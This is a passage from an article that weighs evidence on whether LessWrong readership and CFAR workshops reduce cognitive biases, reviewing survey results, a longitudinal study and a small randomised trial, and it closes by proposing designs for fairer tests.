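| $75 in 60 days is better than $55 today | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| The first migraine drug | no figure | 44% | 57% |

Adjusting for self-reported intelligence and college entrance test scores hardly changed the gaps between the two groups. On the question about Anne, for instance, the gap fell from 27 points to 24.

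The fifth question tested anchoring. Respondents got a random number between 0 and 999, said whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then guessed its height. Among Americans, a number 100 higher raised the average guess by 14 feet. Earlier experiments that also made the randomness obvious had found effects of roughly 28 to 36 for every 100. The most involved readers did no better than the least involved. Their guesses moved by 17 feet for every 100, compared with 9 feet for the least involved, though chance could explain the difference.

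These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. LessWrong readers are self-selected, and people who already reason well may find the site more appealing and stay longer. The earlier studies tested students, who may have tried less hard than volunteers answering at home with no time limit. The drug question lacked a comparison group that saw only two drugs, and a reader who weighed the benefits and drawbacks might have chosen the first drug anyway.

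Familiarity is probably the biggest problem. The hospital question comes from the most famous article in the field, and anyone who remembers the article knows the answer. The anchoring question is different, because knowing about the wheel of fortune experiment doesn't tell a person how tall a redwood is. Involvement showed no sign of helping on that question. One question is weak evidence, but this is the pattern to expect if reading LessWrong taught people the answers to standard problems without changing how they make estimates.

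### A year after a workshop

CFAR later surveyed people who attended its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that 196 people responded shortly before their workshop and 135 of them responded again about a year later.

| Measure | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Uses effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Finds that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
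| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Correct answer to the question about Anne | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (not significant) |

The clear gains were all in how people described themselves. Keys also tested four reasoning errors, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the same one twice. This left too few answers to detect much. On calibration, anchoring and framing (the effect of how a question is put), participants showed no significant bias even before the workshop, so it had no measurable error to reduce. On the question about Anne, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives no evidence that the workshops made people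 less biased, and only weak evidence that they didn't.

Keys acknowledges weaknesses in the other results. People who benefited may have been more willing to answer the second survey. If those who didn't answer had not changed, the true effects would be 69% as large, and the gain of 0.45 would shrink to 0.31. The workshop also taught people which answers were desirable. For instance, it recommends planning for obstacles in advance, and that habit improved the most of the four in the measure of effective approaches.

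There was no control group, so some of these people might have improved anyway. Keys found that those who answered after fifteen months had not gained more than those who answered after six. This counts against steady growth with age, but it doesn't rule out recovery from a low point. Someone who signs up for a workshop because their life feels stuck may feel less stuck within six months, whatever they learned there.

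CFAR had already run a small randomised trial in 2012, comparing 15 applicants admitted at random with 17 who were not admitted. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen, but confidence in handling problems and emotional stability had. Keys warns that with so few people and so many measures, some of the positive results may be flukes. A trial of this size would also usually miss any effect smaller than about one standard deviation, and the average effect in the educational trials of debiasing was 0.26. CFAR teaches people about filtered evidence and should have published everything, but it mentioned the disappointing results in public without writing up the trial in full. It later called this a mistake.

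### What a fair test would need

People inside the movement ran both the survey and the workshop study more than ten years ago. A better test of the workshops would randomly assign applicants to attend now or wait a year. It would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.26. CFAR has said that turning people away for a year is expensive, and a trial this large would cost more. Some of the people waiting should attend a different four-day retreat, because new friends and a break from work could account for much of the gain in happiness.

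The researchers should come from outside, fix their analysis in advance and publish whatever they find. They should test reasoning with problems that no participant has seen, preferably disguised, like the racing case in Paris. Friends who don't know which group a person was in could rate how often that person admits a mistake. CFAR began surveying participants' friends, which is a better measure than asking participants about themselves.

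Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years in a subculture, so they would have to test the movement as a whole in another way. Rationalists could compete in a forecasting tournament against people with similar education and an equal interest in forecasting, on questions that neither group had chosen. Some questions should cover subjects on which rationalists have strong shared opinions, because Cowen and Han would expect them to do worst there. To measure deference, an experimenter could show rationalists the same weak argument with and without Alexander's or Yudkowsky's name on it, and see whether they rate it more highly with the name.
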